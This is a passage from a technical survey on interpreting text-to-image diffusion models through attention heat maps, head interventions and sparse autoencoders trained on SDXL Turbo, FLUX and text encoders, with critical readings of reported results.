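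DAAM weights every attention head equally, although some heads are more relevant to a given concept than others. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored each head by how often a concept, such as animals, received more attention in that head than the other concepts it was compared with. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), they averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. On 100 pictures of animals, the best mean IoU rose from 75.4% for DAAM to 77.7%, while the 30 least relevant heads reached 66.5% at most. The gain over DAAM is fragile, because the choice of 30 heads was based on the same pictures, and using either 20 or 40 heads at the same threshold gave worse results than DAAM.

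Separating the heads may be more useful for diagnosis. Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse for a prompt about a mouse and other office objects. The heads for animals highlighted only the animal, the heads for electronics highlighted only the computer mouse, and DAAM highlighted both.

### Concept tokens in diffusion transformers

In diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text tokens change from block to block, so we can read attention maps only for words in the prompt. Adding another word to get its map would change the picture.

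Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this with extra tokens that can read from the image but not write to it. The user lists some concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "background", and the text encoder turns each into a token. In every block these concept tokens go through the same weights as the prompt's tokens, and they attend to the image patches and to one another:

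o_c = softmax(q_c k_xcᵀ) v_xc

Here q_c holds the concepts' queries, while k_xc and v_xc hold the keys and values of both the image patches and the concepts. The image and prompt tokens do not attend to the concept tokens, so adding the concepts does not change the picture. The output o_c updates the concept tokens before the next block, which keeps them aligned with the image's representation.

The heat map is computed from the attention outputs, which are the weighted sums of the value vectors. For each patch, the method takes the dot product of the patch's output o_x with every concept's output o_c, applies softmax across the concepts, and averages the result over blocks. Each concept's score therefore depends on which other concepts are in the list. If a patch has dot products of 3 with "sloth" and 2 with "background", the two get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding "fur", also with a dot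 product of 3, lowers the share for "sloth" to 0.42, although nothing in the model has changed.

Helbling and colleagues support their choice of outputs with test results. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, outputs gave a mean IoU of 71.0%, against 59.9% for cross-attention weights and 29.7% for the value vectors alone. The score dropped to 62.0% when the concept tokens could not attend to one another. The table compares ConceptAttention with some of the other methods they tested. It includes results on two versions of PascalVOC, another set of photographs, one with a single kind of object per picture and the other with several.

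| Mean IoU in Helbling and colleagues (%) | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Cross-attention, FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
| TextSpan, CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Attention in DINO, an image-only model | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |

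These are real photographs, which the researchers encoded and mixed with noise before running the model on them. For the single-object tests, they also supplied the object's name.

The comparison with DAAM is less reliable than it looks, because DAAM's score clearly depends heavily on the set-up. *AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) remeasured DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 and got 72.1% on ImageNet-Segmentation instead of 47.6%, a difference larger than most differences between methods. ConceptAttention, run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored 72.0%. In the paper's single-class PascalVOC test, ConceptAttention kept its lead over DAAM, with 71.6% against 63.3%.

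Zhang and Zhang also found that maps spread onto similar objects. They built a set of 1,272 images with two or three lookalike objects each and compared the outputs of image patches in Stable Diffusion 3. The average similarity was 79% between patches from the same object and 67% between patches from different lookalikes. The similarity that helps fill in an object's outline can therefore also spread the map to a lookalike. The peak of a map is more reliable than its extent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the position with the most attention for a concept fell inside the right object in 90% of cases. AnchorDiff starts from this peak and spreads outwards only between patches with similar patterns of attention, which raised the ImageNet-Segmentation score to 77.3%.

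*MMDiff* (2026) reuses ConceptAttention's concept tokens to guide segmentation with words such as "object" and "background".

### What a heat map leaves open

A good heat map shows that the model's activations contain information about where the named concept is. It cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to name. Heat maps of sparse autoencoder features don't require a name in advance, but someone then has to work out what each feature represents.

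The map may also mark the wrong object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examined pictures containing a carrot and an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot", the map for "carrot" covered the carrot, but with "a purple carrot", it moved to the eggplant. The second map still correctly shows where the token "carrot" received attention, but not where the carrot is.

Even in the right place, a large attention weight does not guarantee a large effect, because each token adds its value vector multiplied by its weight. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 1. *Seg4Diff* (2025) measured the value vectors in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that those of text tokens were far larger than those of image tokens in certain blocks, especially the ninth.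 Later layers also transform whatever attention has added. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) makes both points about models that answer questions about images, but it also argues that attention weights should correlate with the effect of removing a region. A heat map is therefore a reasonable first guess about what the model relies on.

Some methods draw heat maps without using attention weights to measure influence. In *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025) store the U-net's activations and work backwards through the layers, dividing credit for the output among the parts that contributed to it. This takes the value vectors and later layers into account, but researchers choose the rules for dividing the credit, so the map needs the same check by intervention.

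### Changing a head or a region

*Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for such interventions on a U-net. The user enters a prompt and a seed, selects the denoising steps with a slider, and sees a grid of image positions for every cross-attention head. The user then paints over positions in one or more heads and chooses how to change the heads' output there. "Scaling" multiplies the output by a number. "Encoding" replaces it with the output the head would have produced for a different text.

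Some heads have surprisingly specific effects. When Grabe and colleagues set the output of heads 3 and 4 in layer 9 to zero, a unicorn lost its horn, and when they increased the output, the horn became more prominent. The same two heads affected the horns of other animals, so "horn" describes their effect better than "unicorn". Encoding "unicorn" at the relevant positions gave a Pegasus a horn. Scaling down head 7 in layer 8 removed the Pegasus's wings, leaving an ordinary horse.

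This is much stronger evidence than a heat map that highlights the horn, because removing the heads' output made the horn disappear. But the evidence consists of example pictures. Before claiming that these heads are responsible for horns, one would want to repeat the change over many seeds, silence other pairs of heads in the same layer for comparison, and check what happens to pictures without horns. If silencing the two heads also removes ears or hats, their role is not specific to horns.

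Replacing an output is often a better test than setting it to zero, because zeroing can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes the general form of this replacement, called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and swaps activations between the runs to see which swaps are enough to change the image.

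In diffusion transformers, *Seg4Diff* blurred the attention from image to text one layer at a time. Blurring some layers badly damaged the picture or its match with the prompt, while blurring others changed little. The sensitive layers were those where text and image had already appeared well aligned. The blur affects all words at once, so the result supports the choice of layer but not the map for any single word.

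We can test a single word's map by changing the text information at the positions it marks. Suppose the map for "tuxedo" in the sloth picture marks 60 of 256 positions. We generate the picture again from the same noise, but at those 60 positions we replace the cross-attention outputs with outputs for the prompt without "wearing a tuxedo". In a second run, we do the same at 60 unmarked positions instead. We need this second run because Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor perturbations could produce a significantly different picture. If the tuxedo disappears only in the first run, the model relied on the text it received in the marked region. If the tuxedo remains in both, the information probably arrived by another route, such as self-attention from neighbouring positions. If it disappears in both, the change may have been too disruptive, or the unmarked positions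 may have mattered as well.

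## Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations alone, so nobody has to name a concept first, as they would with an attention map. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo and presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list s of strengths, one for each feature:

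s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_act))

The vector b_pre is a learned baseline, so the features only have to describe how an activation differs from it. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature and gives each feature a score, which b_act can raise or lower. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative scores that remain. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

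ĥ = W_dec s + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's vectors.

In the two-neuron model from earlier, a hat has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and snow has (0.6, −0.8). Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these two vectors. A picture with a prominent hat and a little snow might produce h = (1.7, 0.9). With both biases at zero and each encoder row equal to its dictionary vector, the scores are 1.9 for hat and 0.3 for snow. If k is 2, the decoder recovers h exactly. If k is 1, it returns 1.9 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.52, 1.14), which loses the snow. A real dictionary has more vectors than the activation has entries, so the vectors overlap, and the encoder has to learn weights that differ from them.

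Many earlier autoencoders kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the loss. This is usually a penalty on the sum of the features' strengths, because gradient training can't easily minimise a count. With TopK, researchers set the maximum number of active features directly.

TopK has a side effect. A feature that never makes the top k contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change it. Surkov and colleagues call a feature dead if its strength has been zero for the last 10 million training examples, which is about 39,000 pictures' worth of positions. To revive such features, they add a second term to the loss:

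L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α ‖h − ĥ_aux‖²

Here ĥ_aux is a reconstruction that uses only the 256 highest-scoring dead features, and α is 1/32.

The second term is worth checking against the code before reproducing this. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compare the dead features' reconstruction with the residual h − ĥ, the part that the active features did not reconstruct. This gives the dead features something new to learn. The formula above instead compares their reconstruction with the whole activation, which could lead them to duplicate features that already work. Surkov and colleagues say they follow an existing method from language models, so their formula may be a loose way of writing the same term.

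It also helps to start training with the encoder's weights equal to the decoder's, so that each feature initially responds to its own direction. Another helpful choice is to rescale the dictionary vectors to length one after every training step. Without rescaling, a vector could double in length while its strength halved, leaving the sum unchanged, so we could not compare the strengths of different features.

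### The training data

SDXL Turbo's U-net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. Each one adds an update to the running representation:

D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

where c stands for the text vectors. Surkov and colleagues trained on the update T, because they wanted to know what each block is responsible for. The running total D_out also contains everything that earlier blocks have added, so a "tuxedo" feature found there could be the work of any of them. A feature of the update describes something this block adds. It doesn't identify the part of the block responsible, since each block contains ten layers, with self-attention, cross-attention and a small feed-forward network in each.

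To choose the blocks, they removed each block's update in turn and compared the resulting pictures for five prompts. Four blocks stood out. Removing down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects, removing up.0.1 took away most colours and textures, and removing mid.0 or up.0.0 had subtler effects. This is a sensible way to save effort, but five prompts are few, and a block can look unimportant if other blocks make up for its absence.

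They then generated pictures in a single step from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a public collection. With 16 by 16 positions per picture, this gave 1,500,000 × 256 = 384 million activations per block. Each activation has 1,280 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the data for one block would take up about a terabyte.

Each block has its own autoencoder, which processes each position separately with the same dictionary. The dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of an activation, and this ratio is called the expansion factor. The two matrices together contain about 13 million weights. With 4,096 activations per batch, one pass through the data takes 93,750 training steps.

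For the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 schnell, they kept activations from only a random tenth of the positions in each picture. One million prompts gave about 410 million activations from layer 18. This layer had larger activations than the others and strongly affected the picture in exploratory tests. Each activation has 3,072 numbers, and this autoencoder has 12,288 features, with k set to 20.

### Choosing k and the dictionary size

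The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 100% means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 0%. Surkov and colleagues also replaced each block's update with its reconstruction during generation, and measured how much the picture changed. The table gives results for 100 prompts. The last column is the LPIPS distance from the original picture with 5,120 features and k at 10.

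| Explained variance in Surkov and colleagues (%) | 640 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 5 | 5,120 features, k = 10 | 5,120 features, k = 20 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 74.2 | 0.15 |

With the larger dictionary, doubling k from 10 to 20 adds 5 to 8 percentage points. Making the dictionary eight times larger at k = 10 adds 7 to 12. A human reader has to consider more features at every position when k is larger, and has to name and check more features when the dictionary is larger.

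The version with the best reconstruction uses k = 160. It produces up to 40,960 active entries per block and step across the 256 positions of one picture, compared with 2,560 at k = 10. The average feature is active at about 3% of positions instead of 0.2%, which is too dense for anyone to read a picture's features one by one.

Better reconstruction does not always mean a better explanation. Suppose k were 1,280 and the dictionary contained one vector for each neuron and another for its negative. This would take 2,560 of the 5,120 features and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the features would just be the neurons again, with all their mixed meanings. The limit on k forces the autoencoder to learn vectors that each account for a lot of the activation.

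Surkov and colleagues chose k = 10 as a good trade-off, and most of their pictures of individual features come from that version. They used k = 160 to compare features with neurons on their image-editing benchmark, where a program selects the features and nobody has to interpret them. Most of the evidence that the features are interpretable therefore comes from the k = 10 autoencoders, while the best editing results come from the k = 160 ones.

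A larger dictionary does not always give better results. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained autoencoders on text encoders and used them to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity. On a set of risky prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% with 3,072 features, the smallest dictionary they tried, and to 0.53% with 49,152.

Explained variance is also a poor predictor of how much an error changes the picture. The reconstruction is most accurate for down.2.1, yet replacing the original activation with it changes the picture most, presumably because even a small error in this block can move or reshape objects. Surkov and colleagues call the deviations minor, but an LPIPS distance of 0.26 is more than four times the 0.06 that Gandikota and colleagues measured for a deliberate age edit, though on a different model and different pictures. To keep this error out of their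 interventions, Surkov and colleagues leave the original activation in place and add or subtract the feature's vector.

### From one step to many

The training data came entirely from one-step generation, where the network receives only pure noise. In ordinary generation, it also processes half-finished pictures, so it was unclear whether the dictionary would be useful there. Surkov and colleagues tested the dictionary, without further training, on SDXL Turbo with four steps and on the original SDXL with 20 or more.

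They first measured explained variance at every step for 100 pictures, using the k = 160 autoencoders. It stayed high throughout, even for SDXL, where each picture has four times as many positions. They also measured the cosine similarity between feature strengths at neighbouring steps. The active features settled quickly and changed little for most of the process. Finally, they added features to SDXL during 25-step generation. In their examples, features for tiger texture, beards and a cartoon style had the expected effects.

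The explained variance supports only the claim that the dictionary can still describe the activations, not that a feature means the same thing at step 15 as at step 1. The overlap between neighbouring steps is weaker evidence, because the picture changes little from one step to the next, so almost any description of it would be stable. The interventions test meaning directly, but they are selected examples. Together, the results make it reasonable to try one-step features on a longer process, as long as we check each feature again there. Comparing them with features from an autoencoder trained on SDXL's own activations would show how much is lost in the transfer.

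The transfer may work partly because a one-step model has to do everything in a single pass, from layout to the texture of fur. Surkov and colleagues suggest that its blocks handle composition before material and style, an order that other researchers have observed across the steps of slower models. Because SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL, the two models probably also have similar internal directions. We should not expect the same features to work in an unrelated model.

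They report examples of a similar transfer from one-step FLUX.1 schnell to four-step FLUX.1 schnell and 25-step FLUX.1 dev. Autoencoders designed for many steps, such as those in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), account for how activations change over time.

### Text encoders and CLIP image embeddings

An autoencoder can also be trained on the text encoder's activations, which takes much less compute because collecting the training data doesn't require generating any pictures. Kim and Ghadiyaram did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 dev. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) used the final output of T5, the text encoder that FLUX.1 dev shares with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table compares their set-ups with the one for SDXL Turbo's denoiser.

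| | Surkov and colleagues | Kim and Ghadiyaram, nudity removal | Kamenetsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the activations come from | Updates of four U-net blocks | Layer 10 of 12 in CLIP's text encoder | Final output of T5 |
| Numbers per activation | 1,280 | 768 | 4,096 |
| Features | 5,120 | 3,072 | 65,536 |
| Active at once | 10 or 160 | 32 | 300 |
| Training prompts | 1.5 million | 4,703 | 12 million |

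Kim and Ghadiyaram's training set is very small. With 77 token positions per prompt, it contains at most about 362,000 different activations, so training must have repeated them many times. The prompts also tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The resulting autoencoder still worked on adversarial prompts from other collections, and another, trained on the same prompts for SDXL Turbo, could add winter weather to a scene. But a concept that the prompts rarely mention may well have no feature.

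To steer a picture, they encode a phrase that describes the concept, such as "blood, violence", and add the decoded result to the prompt's activations:

x_new = x + W_dec (λ ENC(x_C))

Here x_C holds the text encoder's activations for the phrase, and a negative λ removes the concept. They switch TopK off for this step because it discarded information needed for good pictures and effective removal. The edit can therefore contain far more than 32 features, so its success doesn't show that any one of them stands for violence. They also tried adding x_C directly, without the autoencoder, and in their examples this removed concepts less completely or damaged the picture, so the autoencoder does seem to contribute to the edit.

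The choice of layer strongly affected how well steering removed violence. With autoencoders trained on layer 10 or 12 of the text encoder, about 44% of pictures from a set of violent prompts still contained violence after steering, compared with 82% to 85% for layers 4, 6 and 8.

Kamenetsky and colleagues edit the tokens one at a time. In a picture of a couple, they made only the man older by changing the features of the token "man". They could use the same directions in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining because both models receive text from T5. Their edit passes the token through the encoder and decoder, so it adds some reconstruction error even at strength zero, although they say it returns the original token at that strength.

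They describe the diffusion model in this set-up as merely a renderer, which is a fair summary of what text-encoder features can explain. These features show how the prompt is represented, such as whether "laughing" has its own feature or which tokens carry the information that a woman is laughing. But the text encoder runs before the first denoising step and never receives the starting noise, so its features are the same for every seed. They can't explain why the sloth has a bow tie with one seed but not another, or why the model drew only one of two animals. Those questions need features from the denoiser, which differ between seeds and have a strength at each position. In a diffusion transformer, where the text tokens keep changing, a feature of T5's output describes only the text representation the denoiser started with.

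A sparse autoencoder can also be trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder, which turns a whole picture into a single vector, called an embedding. Some diffusion models can generate a new picture from such a vector. Surkov and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained an autoencoder on these embeddings and used its features to steer Kandinsky, a model of this type. The features can help show what CLIP encodes about a picture, including visual qualities that are hard to put into a prompt. They have no positions, so they can't show where something is, and they describe the denoiser's input rather than its computation. Stable Diffusion normally receives only text vectors, so these features don't describe anything it uses when it generates a picture from an ordinary prompt.

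### Signs of a bad run

Dead features are the easiest problem to detect. Surkov and colleagues had none at the end of training, but *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95% when TopK autoencoders of the same design were trained on many kinds of models. Every language model tested had some setting that left no dead features, while in many vision and protein models more than half were dead even with the best setting. The share also varied by layer. In one protein model, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

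In the models with many dead features, some activation entries were consistently large and varied little. A plausible explanation is that such an entry adds nearly the same amount to a feature's score every time. If an entry is always close to 100, a feature with a weight of 0.1 on it gets about 10 points from it every time, and features that respond to actual content may never score as high. Subtracting the average activation removes this advantage. Plotting the mean and spread of each entry before training is therefore worthwhile.

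*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser autoencoders (those with a lower k) needed much more data to revive their dead features, especially when the dictionary was large. A run with k = 5 that looks bad may just need more training.

The opposite problem is a feature that takes up one of the k places at almost every position and so gives almost no information about any particular picture. Average activity can't be used to detect such features, because TopK practically fixes the average at k divided by the number of features. With k = 10 and 5,120 features, the average is 0.2% in a healthy run, and also 0.2% if ten features are always active and the other 5,110 are dead. A histogram of how often each feature is active distinguishes the two cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) shows a healthy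 histogram, with a smooth spread from rare to common features and no pile-up near zero.

A high reconstruction error is harder to judge, since there is no agreed threshold. Even the k = 10 autoencoders for SDXL Turbo leave 26% to 41% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part may be noise, or it may include concepts that have no feature. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and capturing a concept that shifts the activations slightly does little to reduce the error, even if the concept is obvious in the image. The best check is to put the reconstruction back into the model, as Surkov and colleagues did, and see what changes in the image. If the sloth's tuxedo disappears, for example, we should not expect to find the tuxedo among that block's features.

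## Following features across denoising steps and in diffusion transformers

A diffusion model processes both pure noise and nearly finished pictures with the same layers, whereas a language model, which also runs many times to produce a text, always takes text as input. A feature that helps to place a large object in the first step may do something different, or nothing, in the fortieth. *TA-SAE* calls this problem temporal polysemanticity. Other concepts may appear late. For example, a feature for the polka dots on a bow tie may stay inactive until near the end because the dots are too fine to exist in a grid that is still mostly noise.

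Researchers can train a separate autoencoder for each denoising step, but then it is hard to follow a feature from one step to the next. A single autoencoder for all steps makes this easy, but may miss what is specific to each step.

### Layout first, then style

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like Surkov and colleagues, they recorded the updates of cross-attention blocks, using the bottleneck and its nearest neighbour on either side. They also trained separate autoencoders for the runs with and without the prompt, and for k values of 10 and 20, making 36 in all. Each has 5,120 features and took an hour or less to train on data from 200,000 prompts, using one graphics card.

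Features from different autoencoders have no built-in correspondence, so Tinaz and colleagues compared them using object names. They generated images from 40,000 new prompts and used automatic tools to outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They then used Word2Vec to turn each feature's object names into vectors and averaged them.

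This let them predict the layout of a picture before it had formed. They used the most active features at each position to assign it a word vector. To locate a church, they marked every position whose vector was similar enough to the one for "church". On 5,000 new prompts, masks from the bottleneck in the first step matched the objects in the finished picture with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process.

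An IoU of 0.26 is a rough match. The bottleneck has only 8 by 8 positions, which limits the precision. Still, marking the whole picture would have scored about 0.20 on the pictures Tang and colleagues annotated. Some of the overlap could also come from the prompt alone, since the sky is usually at the top whatever the seed. Scoring each mask against a picture made from the same prompt with a different seed would show how much the features reveal about this particular layout.

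Tinaz and colleagues then intervened at the bottleneck during the first 40% of the process, the next 40% or the last 20%. To control layout, they tried to confine an object to one quadrant by adding its features' vectors there and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects and used a segmentation model to check where each one ended up. To control style, they took one feature, for a cartoon look, a painting, or sea and sand, and added it at every position. They tested this on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's words at all.

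| Stage in Tinaz and colleagues | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edits counted as successful | Mean rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS of style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Chance level on the quadrant test is 25%. In the early stage, interventions could move objects, but adding a style feature changed the composition without producing the style. In the middle stage, the layout was mostly fixed. An edit meant to put a book in the top left of one picture turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book already in the scene stayed where it was. Style edits worked best at this stage. In the final stage, both kinds of edit changed little except texture. The paper's running text swaps the early and final success rates for style edits, so its table is the better source for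 those results.

The comparison between stages is not quite fair. For layout, the strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage, so the later edits may have failed partly because they were weaker. However, the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures, so a higher strength might not have helped. The success rates for style also make the edits look more effective than they were, because an edit with a random effect would raise the CLIP score about half the time. The mean rise in the score is more informative, and it is three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. The early and final style features were chosen by matching their names to those of the middle-stage features, so a poor match could explain some of the early failures.

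*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* gives evidence about timing that doesn't depend on the choice of features. The researchers used 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, and switched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from one prompt to the other after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50 steps. The 90th percentile of the LPIPS change in the edited area fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04 for the later ones, so a new prompt could change little by step 30. This agrees with Park and colleagues' findings on coarse and fine edits. The evidence that layout forms early is fairly strong, but the evidence that style forms in the middle rests largely on three features in one model.

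### One dictionary for the whole process

*TIDE* uses a single dictionary for all steps and also gives the encoder the denoising step as input. A feature keeps the same direction throughout, but the activations that trigger it can differ from step to step. The method is for diffusion transformers, and the paper reports features at several levels, from 3D structure and object class to finer concepts, as well as better interpretability and control with "reasonable generation quality". *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives a more specific estimate of the benefit of including the step, using related networks trained on FLUX.1 schnell. Without the step as input, the networks for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

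ReSAE, the method that the prompt-switch experiment was designed to test, gives the autoencoder a whole generation at once. It samples the activation at one position at six points in the process and joins the six vectors into one. A feature is then a vector with a part for each of the six points, and it has one strength for the whole generation. The difficulty is that neighbouring activations are very similar. A linear prediction from the previous point explains about 67% of the variance at later points, so an autoencoder trained on the raw activations spends most of its features on content that simply carries over. ReSAE removes the predictable part first:

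r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at point i after rescaling, and W_i and b_i define the linear prediction. Suppose one entry of the activation has the values 8, 4, 2, 5 and 2.5 at the first five points, and the prediction is always half the previous value. The autoencoder receives 8, 0, 0, 4 and 0. The change at the fourth point appears only there in the autoencoder's input, although it still affects the activation at the fifth point.

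The main test was whether a simple classifier could use the features to identify when the prompt changed. It received the differences in feature strength between the switched and unswitched generations and chose among the four switching times, so chance accuracy is 25%. The table compares ReSAE with three other designs at similar sparsity. In its last two columns, "change" means the part that the linear prediction doesn't capture.

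| Design | Switch located, all features | Switch located, five features | Explained variance, activations | Explained variance, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole generation, raw activations | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate autoencoders, trained on the change | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

ReSAE outperforms the other designs whose features span the whole process, but its reconstruction is less accurate. The separate autoencoders locate the switch best because each of their features belongs to one step, so the time can be read from the change in features alone. However, they can't show how a feature develops. The better design depends on whether the goal is to find when a change happens or to follow one feature through it.

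None of this clearly improved editing. When the researchers compared edits that changed the picture by the same amount, most differences between designs were within the margin of error, and adding the average difference in activations, with no dictionary, worked about as well. They also compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style autoencoder on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates pictures from class labels. With five features, ReSAE located a label switch in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style autoencoder in 54%, where chance is 33%. But a classifier that saw only the overall size of the change in the TIDE-style features was right in 90% of cases, so a label switch is a poor test of what individual features reveal about time.

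*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of time during training by fitting its 150 autoencoders to two transformers that generate a picture in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. It then reuses the SANA-Sprint dictionaries unchanged on SANA, the slower model that served as SANA-Sprint's teacher. It adjusts for time only when editing, by scaling the added vector to the typical size of the activations at each step.

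A user chooses a feature by typing a description, such as "red dress". The program converts the text to a vector with SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and picks the feature whose own vector is closest. A feature's vector is the average of the SigLIP 2 vectors for the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the text's vector first works better, because the search then concentrates on the colour.

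Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits, with a mask around the object to be changed. As a reference, they used the full difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from the edited prompt. The best single feature achieved 86% of the reference's gain in SigLIP score on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro and 86% on the SANA teacher. The averages over all 15 dictionaries tested per model were 79%, 69% and 82%. So the transfer to the slower model seems to have reduced performance only slightly, although they didn't train a dictionary on the teacher for comparison.

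These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the result, and each edit is reported at the strength that scored highest. The edits also changed more outside the mask on the teacher (LPIPS 0.23 to 0.25) than on SANA-Sprint (0.15 to 0.18). The reference edit showed a similar increase, so the dictionary is unlikely to be the main cause.

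### Autoencoders on FLUX

Large transformers also have activations that make ordinary autoencoder training fail. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 schnell. Unlike Surkov and colleagues, they recorded the running total, mainly after layer 18. Their first autoencoders explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of the features were dead, even with the loss term meant to revive them. This is apparently because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance, so a few hundred features are enough to describe them.

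To fix this, they rotated the activations onto their principal components and rescaled each component to the same variance, which reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Rescaling the original entries without the rotation worked about as well. Xu and colleagues found an even more extreme case in an early layer of Nitro, where an autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. High explained variance on a transformer therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder uses most of its features.

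Shabalin and colleagues also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary without training an encoder. The algorithm goes through the data and adds an activation as a new entry whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it badly. A search procedure then represents each new activation as a weighted sum of a few entries. Building the dictionary can take minutes, and every entry comes from a known position in a known picture. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the sparse autoencoders.

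To compare how interpretable the entries are, they showed a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pictures that activated an entry most, with the active areas marked in blue. The model wrote a description and then scored how well it fitted individual pictures, from 0 to 1. Sparse autoencoders and ITDA scored about the same. Both generally scored higher than single neurons, although a few neurons had extremely high scores. The paper gives the scores as histograms without averages, so it is hard to tell how large the gap between these methods and single neurons is.

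ITDA and the autoencoder scored equally, but inspection by eye showed that ITDA entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. A description such as "red areas" can be just as accurate as "hats", but someone who wants to remove a hat needs a feature for hats.

Adding the autoencoder's features to the activations often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. For example, adding a feature for anime style changed pictures generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless the earlier layers have produced something related. They added the features in only the first five of seven steps, because using all seven caused visible artefacts. The autoencoder was trained only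 on activations from pure noise, so it may describe the later steps less well.

### Tracing how features affect one another

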